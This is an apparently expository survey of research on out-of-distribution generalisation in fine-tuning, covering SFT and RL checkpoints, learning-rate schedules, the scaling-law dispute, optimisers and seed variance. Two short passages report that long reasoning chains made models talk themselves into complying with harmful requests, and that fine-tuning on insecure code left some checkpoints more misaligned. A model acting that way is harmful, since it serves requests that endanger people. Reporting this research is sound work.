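Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested checkpoints throughout SFT and started RL from many of them. They used Qwen-2.5-7B and the same Llama model on the card game, navigation, and a matrix task in which models trained to find a matrix's rank then had to compute a determinant.

When the Llama model learned the card game, its answers had the right format by checkpoint 50. OOD accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined until SFT ended at checkpoint 1,100. Meanwhile, ID accuracy kept rising and the loss on ID test data kept falling. Jin and colleagues call this decline OOD forgetting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it doesn't show up in the ID test loss, so a developer with only ID data would get no warning.

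They suggest that OOD accuracy peaks because the model gets better at arithmetic but also follows the training rule more often, counting a jack as 10 when the prompt says 11. A correct OOD answer requires both correct arithmetic and the new rule. Suppose arithmetic success rises from 20% to 40% to 60% over three checkpoints, while success at applying the new rule falls from 80% to 60% to 20%. If the two are independent, OOD accuracy goes from 16% to 24% to 12%.

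Jin and colleagues reproduced RL's advantage over SFT on all three tasks when they compared final checkpoints. But they could always find an earlier SFT checkpoint with higher OOD accuracy than the model after RL. They conclude that RL mostly restores what the model lost late in SFT.

The restoration also depends on which checkpoint RL starts from. With the Llama model, it worked only when RL started between about checkpoint 420 and checkpoint 1,200, where roughly 40% to 80% of the model's ID answers were correct. Jin and colleagues argue that RL needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from. They found a similar range when they applied GRPO, another RL algorithm, to Qwen on the card game. The table shows 6 of the 16 starting checkpoints.

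| Starting checkpoint | ID accuracy, SFT only (%) | ID accuracy, SFT then RL (%) | OOD accuracy, SFT only (%) | OOD accuracy, SFT then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09 | 20.59 | 19.67 | 16.67 |
| 400 | 32.48 | 33.29 | 15.38 | 16.67 |
| 800 | 46.58 | 47.74 | 14.10 | 19.67 |
| 1,100 | 57.26 | 63.25 | 13.68 | 16.24 |
| 1,300 | 60.70 | 57.26 | 17.95 | 8.55 |
| 1,600 | 67.52 | 73.08 | 12.82 | 9.83 |

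RL raised OOD accuracy when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the other eight. A researcher who tried only checkpoint 800 would conclude that RL generalises well, and one who tried only checkpoint 1,300 would conclude the opposite.

The best OOD score after RL is 19.67%, the same as the best from SFT alone. This supports the claim that RL restores OOD accuracy without exceeding the earlier peak. But the SFT checkpoint with that score has an ID accuracy of only 20%, compared with 48% for the RL model. RL can therefore match SFT's best OOD accuracy while performing much better on the original task.

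In a broader experiment, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on Open-R1, a public set of worked reasoning problems, and then applied RL on mathematics problems. They measured OOD performance as the average of six benchmarks. Three mainly test knowledge and reasoning (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA), and the other three test instruction following (IFEval), safety and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). The table gives the overall average and the average for each group of three.

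| Benchmarks | Best OOD checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA | 42.91 | 41.64 | 45.82 |
| IFEval, safety, TruthfulQA | 67.61 | 60.58 | 63.47 |

RL appears to add 3.5 points of OOD performance over the end of SFT, but the same post-RL model scores 0.6 points below the best earlier checkpoint.

However, the two halves of the average differ. On knowledge and reasoning, the model after RL beats the best earlier checkpoint by almost 3 points, while on the other three tests it recovers less than half of the loss. So the claim that RL only restores lost performance holds for this average but not for every ability in it. The gain on MMLU-Pro may be small in absolute terms. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/70, and if the test had 70 questions, the model after RL answered three more correctly than the best earlier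 checkpoint.

### How firm the early peak is

In the broader experiment, the best OOD checkpoint was the pretrained model before any SFT. Its scores match those Jin and colleagues list elsewhere for the base model, and they label the corresponding scores of the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B as checkpoint 0. SFT on Open-R1 therefore reduced average OOD performance without first raising it. These results support the decline and partial recovery, but not the early peak.

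In the controlled tasks, the peak also sometimes came late in SFT. On the card game, the best OOD checkpoint came early, at 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen. In the other four combinations of model and task, it came at 45 of 60, 95 of 100, 50 of 140 and 650 of 800. Three of these four peaks came after more than 70% of SFT.

The highest of several OOD test scores is also likely to be high partly by chance. For the run that peaks at checkpoint 140, Jin and colleagues list a score on the 234-problem card-game test at every tenth checkpoint. From checkpoint 60 to 150, the ten scores range from 13.25% to 17.52%, with a mean of 15.6% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If all ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 17.6%. The actual peak is 17.52%, so there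 is no good evidence that checkpoint 140 is better than its neighbours.

This matters when the RL model's score comes from a fixed final checkpoint, because then luck in choosing the best checkpoint can raise only the SFT model's score. The GRPO sweep is fairer because it takes the best of 16 candidates both before and after RL, and the two scores tie. In the broader experiment, the best checkpoint and the model after RL differ by 0.6 points, which is too little to rank them.

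Luck cannot explain the decline itself. Jin and colleagues list results for one card-game run at every hundredth checkpoint. Its OOD accuracy fell from 16.24% at checkpoint 100 to 4.70% at checkpoint 1,200, or from 38 correct answers to 11, while its ID accuracy rose from 24.79% to 76.07%. On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, this run moves down and to the right, a much stronger departure from a rising line than in BiT models, whose OOD accuracy kept increasing. The decline was less regular in the Qwen sweep, where OOD accuracy was back near 18% at checkpoints 1,200 and 1,300 before it fell again.

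Jin and colleagues had some success in slowing the loss of OOD accuracy. They separated each weight matrix into directions and their strengths, and found that changes in the directions affected OOD accuracy far more. When they kept SFT from changing the strongest directions, OOD accuracy at checkpoint 1,200 was 7.69% instead of 4.70%, with almost the same ID accuracy. At checkpoint 1,100 the protected model was slightly worse, so the benefit is uncertain and at best partial.

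Researchers have found similar declines in other fields. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that OOD accuracy consistently peaked after less SFT than ID accuracy did. In one model trained on DNA tasks, ID accuracy rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16. OOD accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs and fell to 68% by epoch 32.

The training method can determine whether OOD accuracy declines at all. *DemoPSD* (2026) compares two forms of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher version of itself. Both began with similar accuracy on an OOD test of graduate-level science questions, so a comparison at the start of training would have shown little difference between them. Under the older method, SDPO, accuracy peaked early and then fell, dropping in chemistry from 40.45% to 28.62%. Under the new method, it remained stable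 and ended 7.91 points higher on average.

### Runs that dip first and recover later

If OOD accuracy can peak early, testing only the last checkpoint makes SFT look worse than it could be. A run that is too short can also make SFT look harmful. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that OOD performance can fall at first and then rise above its starting level.

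Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on 20,480 mathematics problems. The answers included a long chain of thought, a written record of the reasoning with its attempts, checks and corrections. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little on some other subjects and had become worse at following instructions. This agreed with earlier reports that supervised fine-tuning generalises poorly. When training continued for eight epochs, several out-of-distribution scores dipped, recovered and ended above those of the original model.

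The model's answers grew much longer when performance dipped and shorter again as it recovered. At early checkpoints, they often copied the style of long reasoning and kept exploring useless paths. Later, the model checked its work more and reached correct answers in fewer words.

The team also compared three training schedules, each with 640 weight updates. The third used batches eight times as large as the other two, so it processed eight times as many examples.

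| Training | GPQA-Diamond, science (%) | LiveCodeBench, coding (%) | IFEval, instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 examples, one epoch | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, eight epochs | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, eight epochs, larger batches | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

Repeating a small set of examples worked much better than training once on a larger set. SFT appears to hurt instruction following after a single pass and to help it after eight passes with larger batches.

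Ren and colleagues report the last checkpoint of each run, so these results avoid the bias that comes from choosing a peak. They found similar dynamics with other random seeds, another source of answers, training data about code, and several other model families. Part of the gain might come from teaching an untuned base model how to present its answers, but this cannot account for most of it. When they removed the chains of thought and kept only the final step-by-step solutions, the science score reached 48.3%, compared with 63.3% with the chains.

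Recovery did not happen under all conditions. It depended on the following:

- **Data quality.** With human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the science score ended at 38.4% and the coding score at 20.4%, both below the base model. There was little or no recovery during training.
- **Model capability.** Under the same training, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, models with 8 and 4 billion parameters improved less, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing or got worse.
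- **Training intensity.** With 16 epochs at a high, constant learning rate, several scores dipped, recovered and then fell again, and accuracy in mathematics fell too.
- **The ability tested.** Long chains of thought made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even as their reasoning improved. Responses in which the model talked itself into complying rose from 6.3% in the base model to 67.3%.

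SFT also beat RL on all five reasoning benchmarks when both methods had the same number of weight updates. Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is generally better, since the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to reward design.

Work on language-model agents also supports longer training. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete multi-step tasks in simulated households and science laboratories, then tested them on task types absent from training. Success on the new types often kept rising after validation loss had begun to increase. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore have produced a weaker agent, so the team fixed the number of epochs in advance and advised even longer runs when OOD performance is the main goal. Jin and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in the card game,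 where OOD loss and OOD accuracy both rose between checkpoints 50 and 140.

But longer training does not remove every gap. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares SFT on answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 answers reached a lower training loss but generalised worse. Extending SFT from 1,500 to 4,500 steps, until test performance stopped improving, did not close the gap for either base model.

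The early peaks and the early dips probably come from different situations. In the card game, the model trains on a rule that is wrong in the OOD test, so further training can strengthen the wrong habit. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, a habit such as checking one's work is useful in mathematics, science and coding alike, but a model needs time to learn it properly. Model size may also explain part of the disagreement. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on long reasoning, its IFEval score fell from 54.16% to 39.37% over 2,400 steps with no sign of recovery. The weaker models in Ren and colleagues' experiments similarly failed to benefit.

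All these language models were pretrained, so pretraining alone cannot explain why OOD performance peaks early in some runs and dips in others. The checkpoint where fine-tuning starts does seem to matter. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports the effects of applying the same fine-tuning to different pretraining checkpoints, using insecure computer code that can make a language model behave badly on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

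## How schedules and optimiser settings move the points

A checkpoint from epoch 50 of a 100-epoch run usually differs from the final model of a 50-epoch run, even if both networks start from the same weights and see the same examples in the same order. The difference comes from the learning rate. Under the widely used cosine schedule, the learning rate at step *t* of a run of *T* steps is

η(*t*) = η₀ × (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)) / 2,

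which falls from η₀ at the start to zero at the end. At epoch 50, the longer run still has half its initial learning rate, while the shorter run has none left. Their histories differ too. Over those 50 epochs, the learning rate averages 82% of η₀ in the longer run and 50% in the shorter one.

At a high learning rate, the weights keep overshooting the points where the loss is low. As the rate decays, the weights settle and the loss usually drops. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) notes that a cosine schedule gives the best loss only if its length matches that of the run, and that checkpoints taken midway understate how well the model could do after that much training.

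Under a decaying schedule, later checkpoints of a run have trained for longer, have a lower learning rate and usually have higher ID accuracy. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026), for example, image classifiers train for 50 epochs on a cosine schedule, and most measurements come from epochs 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the schedule ends at zero, the learning rate falls from 98% to 10% of its initial value between epochs 5 and 40. A change in robustness over those epochs could come from the extra training, the lower learning rate or both.

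### The scaling-law dispute

The best-documented dispute over this kind of fault concerns how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a language model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Training a model with *N* parameters (weights) on *D* tokens (pieces of text) takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so for a fixed *C*, a larger model must train on less text. Researchers describe the best model size for each *C* by a power law, *N* ∝ *C*^*a*.

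In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent *a* at 0.73, so with ten times the computing budget, the best model would have 5.4 times as many parameters but train on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally, with an exponent of 0.5, so both would increase by a factor of 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same computing budget.

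Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had affected the exponent Kaplan and colleagues reported. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the schedule to each token budget, so their results for short training came from checkpoints at which the learning rate had barely decayed. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent.

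Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size, then corrected the differences one after another. The table shows the exponent on two text collections and the range of the best token-to-parameter ratio on the second.

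| Set-up, each row adding a correction | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8–1,536 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9–232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7–50 |
| Match the decay to each token budget | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10–39 |
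| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14–16 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to the budget made little difference, although the original schedule was badly mismatched. It spread the decay over about 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used under 10 billion, so their learning rate fell by less than 1.5%. In the last row, a constant learning rate gives Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, so decay is not needed to obtain it.

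The length of warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, did matter. Kaplan and colleagues had set it to suit very long runs, so small models had to train on more text than was otherwise best just to get past it. This made the best model size at small compute budgets look smaller than it was, so the best size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song applied this count to small models simulated from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models. One decayed run per model gave an exponent of 0.46, and six runs of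 different lengths, each fully decayed, gave 0.49. If anything, the schedule mismatch lowered the exponent, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had supposed that it raised it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, attributing the error to extrapolating from early training, before the models had converged. Researchers still have good reason to keep different schedules separate. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) does so by including in its fit only those runs from Porian and colleagues that used one type of schedule.

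Porian and colleagues found that cosine learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, even for larger models, but hardly changed which model size was best. Decay could similarly move every point on an ID/OOD plot, raising both accuracies without changing the relation between them. A difference in learning rate between two checkpoints is therefore not enough to show that the trend through them is spurious.

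### Weight decay on iWildCam

Some settings seem to change the relation itself. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, Miller and colleagues trained ten architectures with four learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 and 0.01). They trained each combination from random weights and from ImageNet-pretrained weights, and plotted the models from the final epoch. They scored the models by macro F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications and gives every species equal weight.

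The fine-tuned models without weight decay lay on a common line, within measurement error. Those with weight decay seemed to lie above it. For models trained from random weights, the scores were too noisy to show whether weight decay had any effect.

The models with the best ID and OOD scores used no weight decay. A researcher selecting for effective robustness would therefore have picked a model that identified fewer animals correctly on both familiar and new cameras.

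On CIFAR-10, the same team varied the weight decay of ResNets from 0.00001 to 100,000 and momentum from 0.33 to 0.99, and the models stayed on one line. (Momentum carries part of each weight adjustment into the next.) The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the distribution shift or on pretraining.

The Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues shows how the shift can matter. Let the ID noise have covariance Σ, and let the OOD data add noise of variance τ² in every direction. For a linear classifier with weights θ and class means ±μ,

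Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ),

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + τ²‖θ‖²).

A classifier with a long weight vector does badly under such a shift unless it also separates the classes much better. Suppose one feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second has class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are equally informative on ID data, and the best ID classifier gives the second ten times the weight of the first because its values are ten times smaller. A penalty on large weights can make the two weights equal. The table shows the effect of adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features.

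| Weights on the two features | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10, no penalty | 92.1 | 64.9 |
| 1 and 1, with penalty | 86.3 | 81.5 |

The penalty lowers ID accuracy by 6 points and raises OOD accuracy by 17 points, because the added noise swamps the faint second feature. Models trained with different penalties would lie on a falling line. If the shift only multiplied Σ by a constant, the line would rise.

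The iWildCam result may also have arisen simply because weight decay slowed the models' progress on the task. All the fine-tuned iWildCam models trained for 12 epochs, so slower progress would leave the penalised models resembling earlier checkpoints. Those checkpoints often lie above the line, since the effective robustness of pretrained models tends to peak partway through fine-tuning. Training the penalised models for longer would test this explanation.

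### Adaptive and non-adaptive optimisers

The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the whole gradient by one learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp also scale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared three non-adaptive optimisers (SGD, SGD with momentum and Nesterov momentum) with two adaptive ones (RMSProp and Adam), using over 20,000 models trained for 12 tasks. Among models with similarly high ID accuracy, SGD with momentum had higher OOD accuracy than Adam on 11 of the 12 tasks. The table gives each group's best OOD score on seven tasks, with models selected on the test domain.

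| Task | Best non-adaptive (%) | Best adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 99.43 | 99.29 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 89.55 | 89.30 |
| Terra Incognita | 63.21 | 62.31 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 80.09 | 77.90 |
| DomainNet | 62.24 | 58.48 |
| CivilComments | 60.07 | 46.82 |
| Colored MNIST, four-layer network | 40.56 | 89.30 |

The non-adaptive group scored higher on 10 of the 12 tasks by this measure, but several of its leads are under one point. On most tasks it also had three optimisers to the other group's two, which gave it more chances of a high score. The gaps on DomainNet and CivilComments are too large to dismiss on these grounds. On the Backgrounds Challenge, where the OOD images have swapped backgrounds, the team compared only momentum SGD and Adam. The two had the same best ID accuracy but differed by 2.2 points in best OOD accuracy.

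The result is strongly reversed on Colored MNIST, whose labels contain deliberate errors, and adaptive optimisers do better. According to Naganuma and colleagues, models trained with non-adaptive optimisers learned the misleading colours, while those trained with adaptive optimisers memorised the training examples, including the errors, and this overfitting helped because it made them rely less on colour.

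The shape of the relation between ID and OOD accuracy also varied across datasets, even on probit axes. On DomainNet the points followed a straight line. On PACS and most of the other domain-generalisation datasets the curve steepened, so that small gains at high ID accuracy came with large gains in OOD accuracy. On CivilComments the curve flattened, and further ID gains brought almost no OOD gain. Plotting only the most accurate models from a steepening curve could produce something close to the vertical strip that Wenzel and colleagues found in some PACS plots.

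These results seem to conflict with the single line on CIFAR-10, but differences in design could explain this. Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep did not compare SGD with Adam, and most of Naganuma and colleagues' tasks involve larger shifts than the one from CIFAR-10 to its reproductions.

Naganuma and colleagues' sampling could also have shaped their curves. They chose the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, and they optimised for high ID accuracy. They therefore sampled mostly settings that worked well on ID data, and those settings may differ between optimisers.

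They also matched models only coarsely by ID accuracy, averaging OOD accuracy within bins ten percentage points wide. The SGD models in the top bin could therefore have had higher ID accuracy than the Adam models there. On a steepening curve, a difference of two or three points could produce an apparent advantage in robustness. Much narrower bins would make the comparison more convincing.

Naganuma and colleagues trained every model on a given task for the same number of epochs. Adam often converges faster than SGD, so it can be at a later stage of learning at the same epoch. They checked the effect of stopping early and concluded that the fixed training length had not made the comparison unfair.

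### Learning rates

Andreassen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that effective robustness can change without learning-rate decay. They trained the last layer of a pretrained BiT model on ImageNet at a constant rate of 0.001, and its effective robustness still rose and then faded, so decay cannot have caused the fade in that run. In other last-layer experiments they tried learning-rate schedules and saw no significant change, which fits their finding that the size of the learning rate made little difference.

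This makes training time, or the growing fit to the new task, the likelier cause of the fade in pretrained models. Learning-rate decay may still have an effect of its own. A constant-rate run shows only what happens without decay, and a small effect could be hard to see beside a rise and fall of several points.

By contrast, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report that the learning rate matters a great deal. Their training sets contain an easy spurious feature and a harder feature that always predicts the label. In one, Double MNIST, each image shows two digits. The dimmer digit determines the label, and the brighter one matches it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with large learning rates relied more on the dim digit and were more accurate on test images where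 the bright digit was uninformative.

Barsbey and colleagues trace the benefit to the few training examples in which the two features disagree. With a large learning rate, a network that relies on the easy feature gets these examples wrong with high confidence. Confident errors have a high loss, so they push the network harder towards the other feature.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears because they measure different things. Barsbey and colleagues report accuracy on balanced test data or on the worst group, and they do not fit a baseline relating OOD accuracy to ID accuracy. A better learning rate could raise both their measure and ID accuracy, moving a model up the line without making it effectively robust, as in the CIFAR-10 sweep by Miller and colleagues. The studies also use different data. Double MNIST has a built-in spurious feature that a large learning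 rate can counteract, while the CIFAR-10 test sets have no such feature.

### Separating decay from training time

None of the main experiments by Miller, Naganuma or Andreassen and their colleagues compares completed runs of several lengths with undecayed checkpoints at the same steps. Recent work on training dynamics by Wang and colleagues and by Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, 2026) does not provide this comparison either, because it does not measure OOD accuracy.

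The comparison needs two sets of models with the same architecture, data and initial learning rate:

1. Completed runs of, say, 25, 50, 100 and 200 epochs, each with its own schedule that decays to zero.
2. Checkpoints at epochs 25, 50, 100 and 200 of a single run at a constant learning rate.

Each completed run can then be compared with a model trained on the same number of examples without learning-rate decay. Warmup should be the same length in every run and much shorter than 25 epochs, or it will distort the shortest run as it did the small language models.

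The full experiment takes 575 epochs of training. A shorter version, which takes 275, keeps the 200-epoch constant-rate run and starts branches from it at epochs 20, 40, 80 and 160. Each branch decays the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of the run's planned length, so the branches end at epochs 25, 50, 100 and 200. This version also isolates the effect of the final decay better, because the two runs in each pair share the first four-fifths of their training. With a full cosine schedule, the completed run has a lower learning rate almost from the start.

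Both members of a pair should see the same batches after they separate, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. One pair per length is too few, because two branches can diverge for reasons unrelated to the schedule, and only repeated runs can show how much of a difference is due to chance. Liu and colleagues found that a tiny change to a language model's weights at step 2,000 altered 28 of its 200 answers on a later test, although its accuracy stayed at 56.0%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the answers.

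Decay will probably raise ID accuracy, so researchers should compare the completed runs and the undecayed checkpoints as curves on the ID/OOD plot as well as pair by pair. If both sets follow the same curve, decay only moves models along it, and researchers can use checkpoints from an ordinary run instead of completed runs to find the shape of the trend. If the completed runs lie above or below the undecayed checkpoints at equal ID accuracy, decay itself changes robustness, and a trend along an ordinary run combines the effects of decay and longer training.

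## How much random seeds change the picture

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually reach almost the same ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracies may be almost equal or tens of points apart. The OOD gap shows how far a point on an ID/OOD plot could have moved with a different seed.

### Large differences at equal ID accuracy

The best-known example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on MNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started from the same pretrained weights. Only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples varied.

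On held-out MNLI data, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. This 1.2-point range is no wider than chance would produce. With 9,815 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.37 points, so the best and worst of 100 independent scores would typically differ by about 1.8 points.

The OOD test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which three common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the other's words. A model that uses this shortcut will predict that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On the pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

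On an ID/OOD plot, these models would form a vertical strip about one point wide and 50 points high. The height depends heavily on which examples are counted. The 50-point range comes from one of the six main categories in HANS, and the models were fairly consistent on the other five. If all six count equally, a rise from 5% to 55% in that category adds only about 8 points to the overall score. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), 16 runs of the standard-size BERT had a standard deviation of 4 points on HANS as a whole, compared with 0.2 on MNLI. Smaller BERT models varied by less than half a point, but only because they all scored between 50% and 52%, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

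Training details other than the seed mattered more in that comparison. With a different training program, the standard-size BERT averaged 54% on HANS instead of 69%, although its MNLI accuracy was about 84% both times. The three runs behind the lower average had a standard deviation of less than a point, so close agreement between seeds did not mean that the result would hold for a slightly different training setup.

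D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat such results as a separate kind of failure. They argue that if models failed OOD only because relying on a misleading cue helps on the training data, models trained identically except for the seed should all fail in the same way. When they fail differently, the training data don't determine which features a model uses, and the choice depends arbitrarily on the seed.

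To test for this, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a large BiT model 30 times from one pretrained checkpoint, varying the seed and how they initialised the new weights. The table shows mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. Except for ObjectNet, the shifted sets contain ImageNet images with a corruption applied at its highest strength.

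| Test set | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread across random seeds is about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as large on ObjectNet. A stronger model does not always vary less. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

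The same team found mixed results in medicine. Ten models for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of such images did not explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions also seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could account for this in three of the four types tested. The *p*-value of 0.03 for the fourth is weak evidence, because a set of four tests would produce one that low by chance about 11% of the time.

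Camelyon17 shows a much larger spread. At 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. Seeds explain only part of this range, because the models also differed in architecture and the spread remained after averaging over ten runs. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced this version of the dataset, reports a standard deviation of 6.4 points in OOD accuracy across ten runs that differed only in their seed. Ten scores with that standard deviation typically span about 20 points, less than half the range Miller and colleagues found.

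A large spread across random seeds makes it hard to compare training methods. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) reports average accuracies on Camelyon17 of 70.3% for ERM and 71.5% for the robustness method V-REx, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 8.3 points. Even with ten runs of each, the 1.2-point lead would have a standard error of 3.3 points.

The seed matters on Camelyon17 mainly because it changes the features the network learns. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports that ordinary retraining of the classifier on top of a frozen network gave almost the same accuracy with every seed. A method that searched for different classifiers on the same frozen features found a wider range of accuracies than complete retraining with ten seeds. Ten seeds therefore do not show the full range of accuracies possible for models that fit the ID data.

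### Shifts on which seeds matter less

On the shifts with the tightest linear trends, changing the seed can hardly move a model off the line. Each point in Miller and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 is a single model, so the scatter around their nearly perfect lines already includes seed differences.

Other tests show moderate variation across seeds. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, trained 100 medium-sized BERT models, combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. Accuracy varied on OOD tests of antonyms and numerical reasoning, but less than on HANS. They found a similar spread when they tested 100 CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images.

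Ding and colleagues also provide evidence that the HANS differences are real. They measured how differently McCoy and colleagues' models internally represented ordinary MNLI sentences, without using any HANS data. The further a model's representation was from that of the best HANS model, the lower its HANS accuracy tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57. The same measures hardly predicted accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with correlations of about 0.05. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be partly because OOD accuracy varied less among the CIFAR-10 models.

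### Seeds that fall into two groups

In some experiments, most seeds succeed and a few fail, with none in between. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell whether two objects in an image are the same. Their best model, a vision transformer with CLIP pretraining fine-tuned on pairs of abstract squiggles, had a median accuracy of at least 96.7% on each of three OOD sets: handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

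One of its five seeds did much worse on all three sets, as did two of five in Tartaglini and colleagues' second-best model, a CLIP ResNet fine-tuned on handwritten characters. They attribute all the randomness in these runs to the order of the training examples, so the new classifier may have added nothing to this variation. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often such failures occur, because one failure in five runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%.

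In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied two groups in a more controlled setting, training small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 50 seeds per dataset. In every ID example, moving either the main clause's auxiliary verb (the correct rule) or the first auxiliary verb (the shortcut) to the front gives the right answer. The rules give different answers on OOD examples such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct rule moves "does" and the shortcut moves "doesn't". Models reached 100% ID accuracy with either rule, but the correct rule gives 100% OOD accuracy and the shortcut gives 0%.

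The training data also included statements that the models only had to copy, some of which favoured the correct rule and some the shortcut. When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds, models trained with different seeds learned different rules. Runs whose OOD accuracy settled ended close to 0% or 100%. Others kept oscillating and could end anywhere in between, so the two groups are clear only after excluding the unstable runs.

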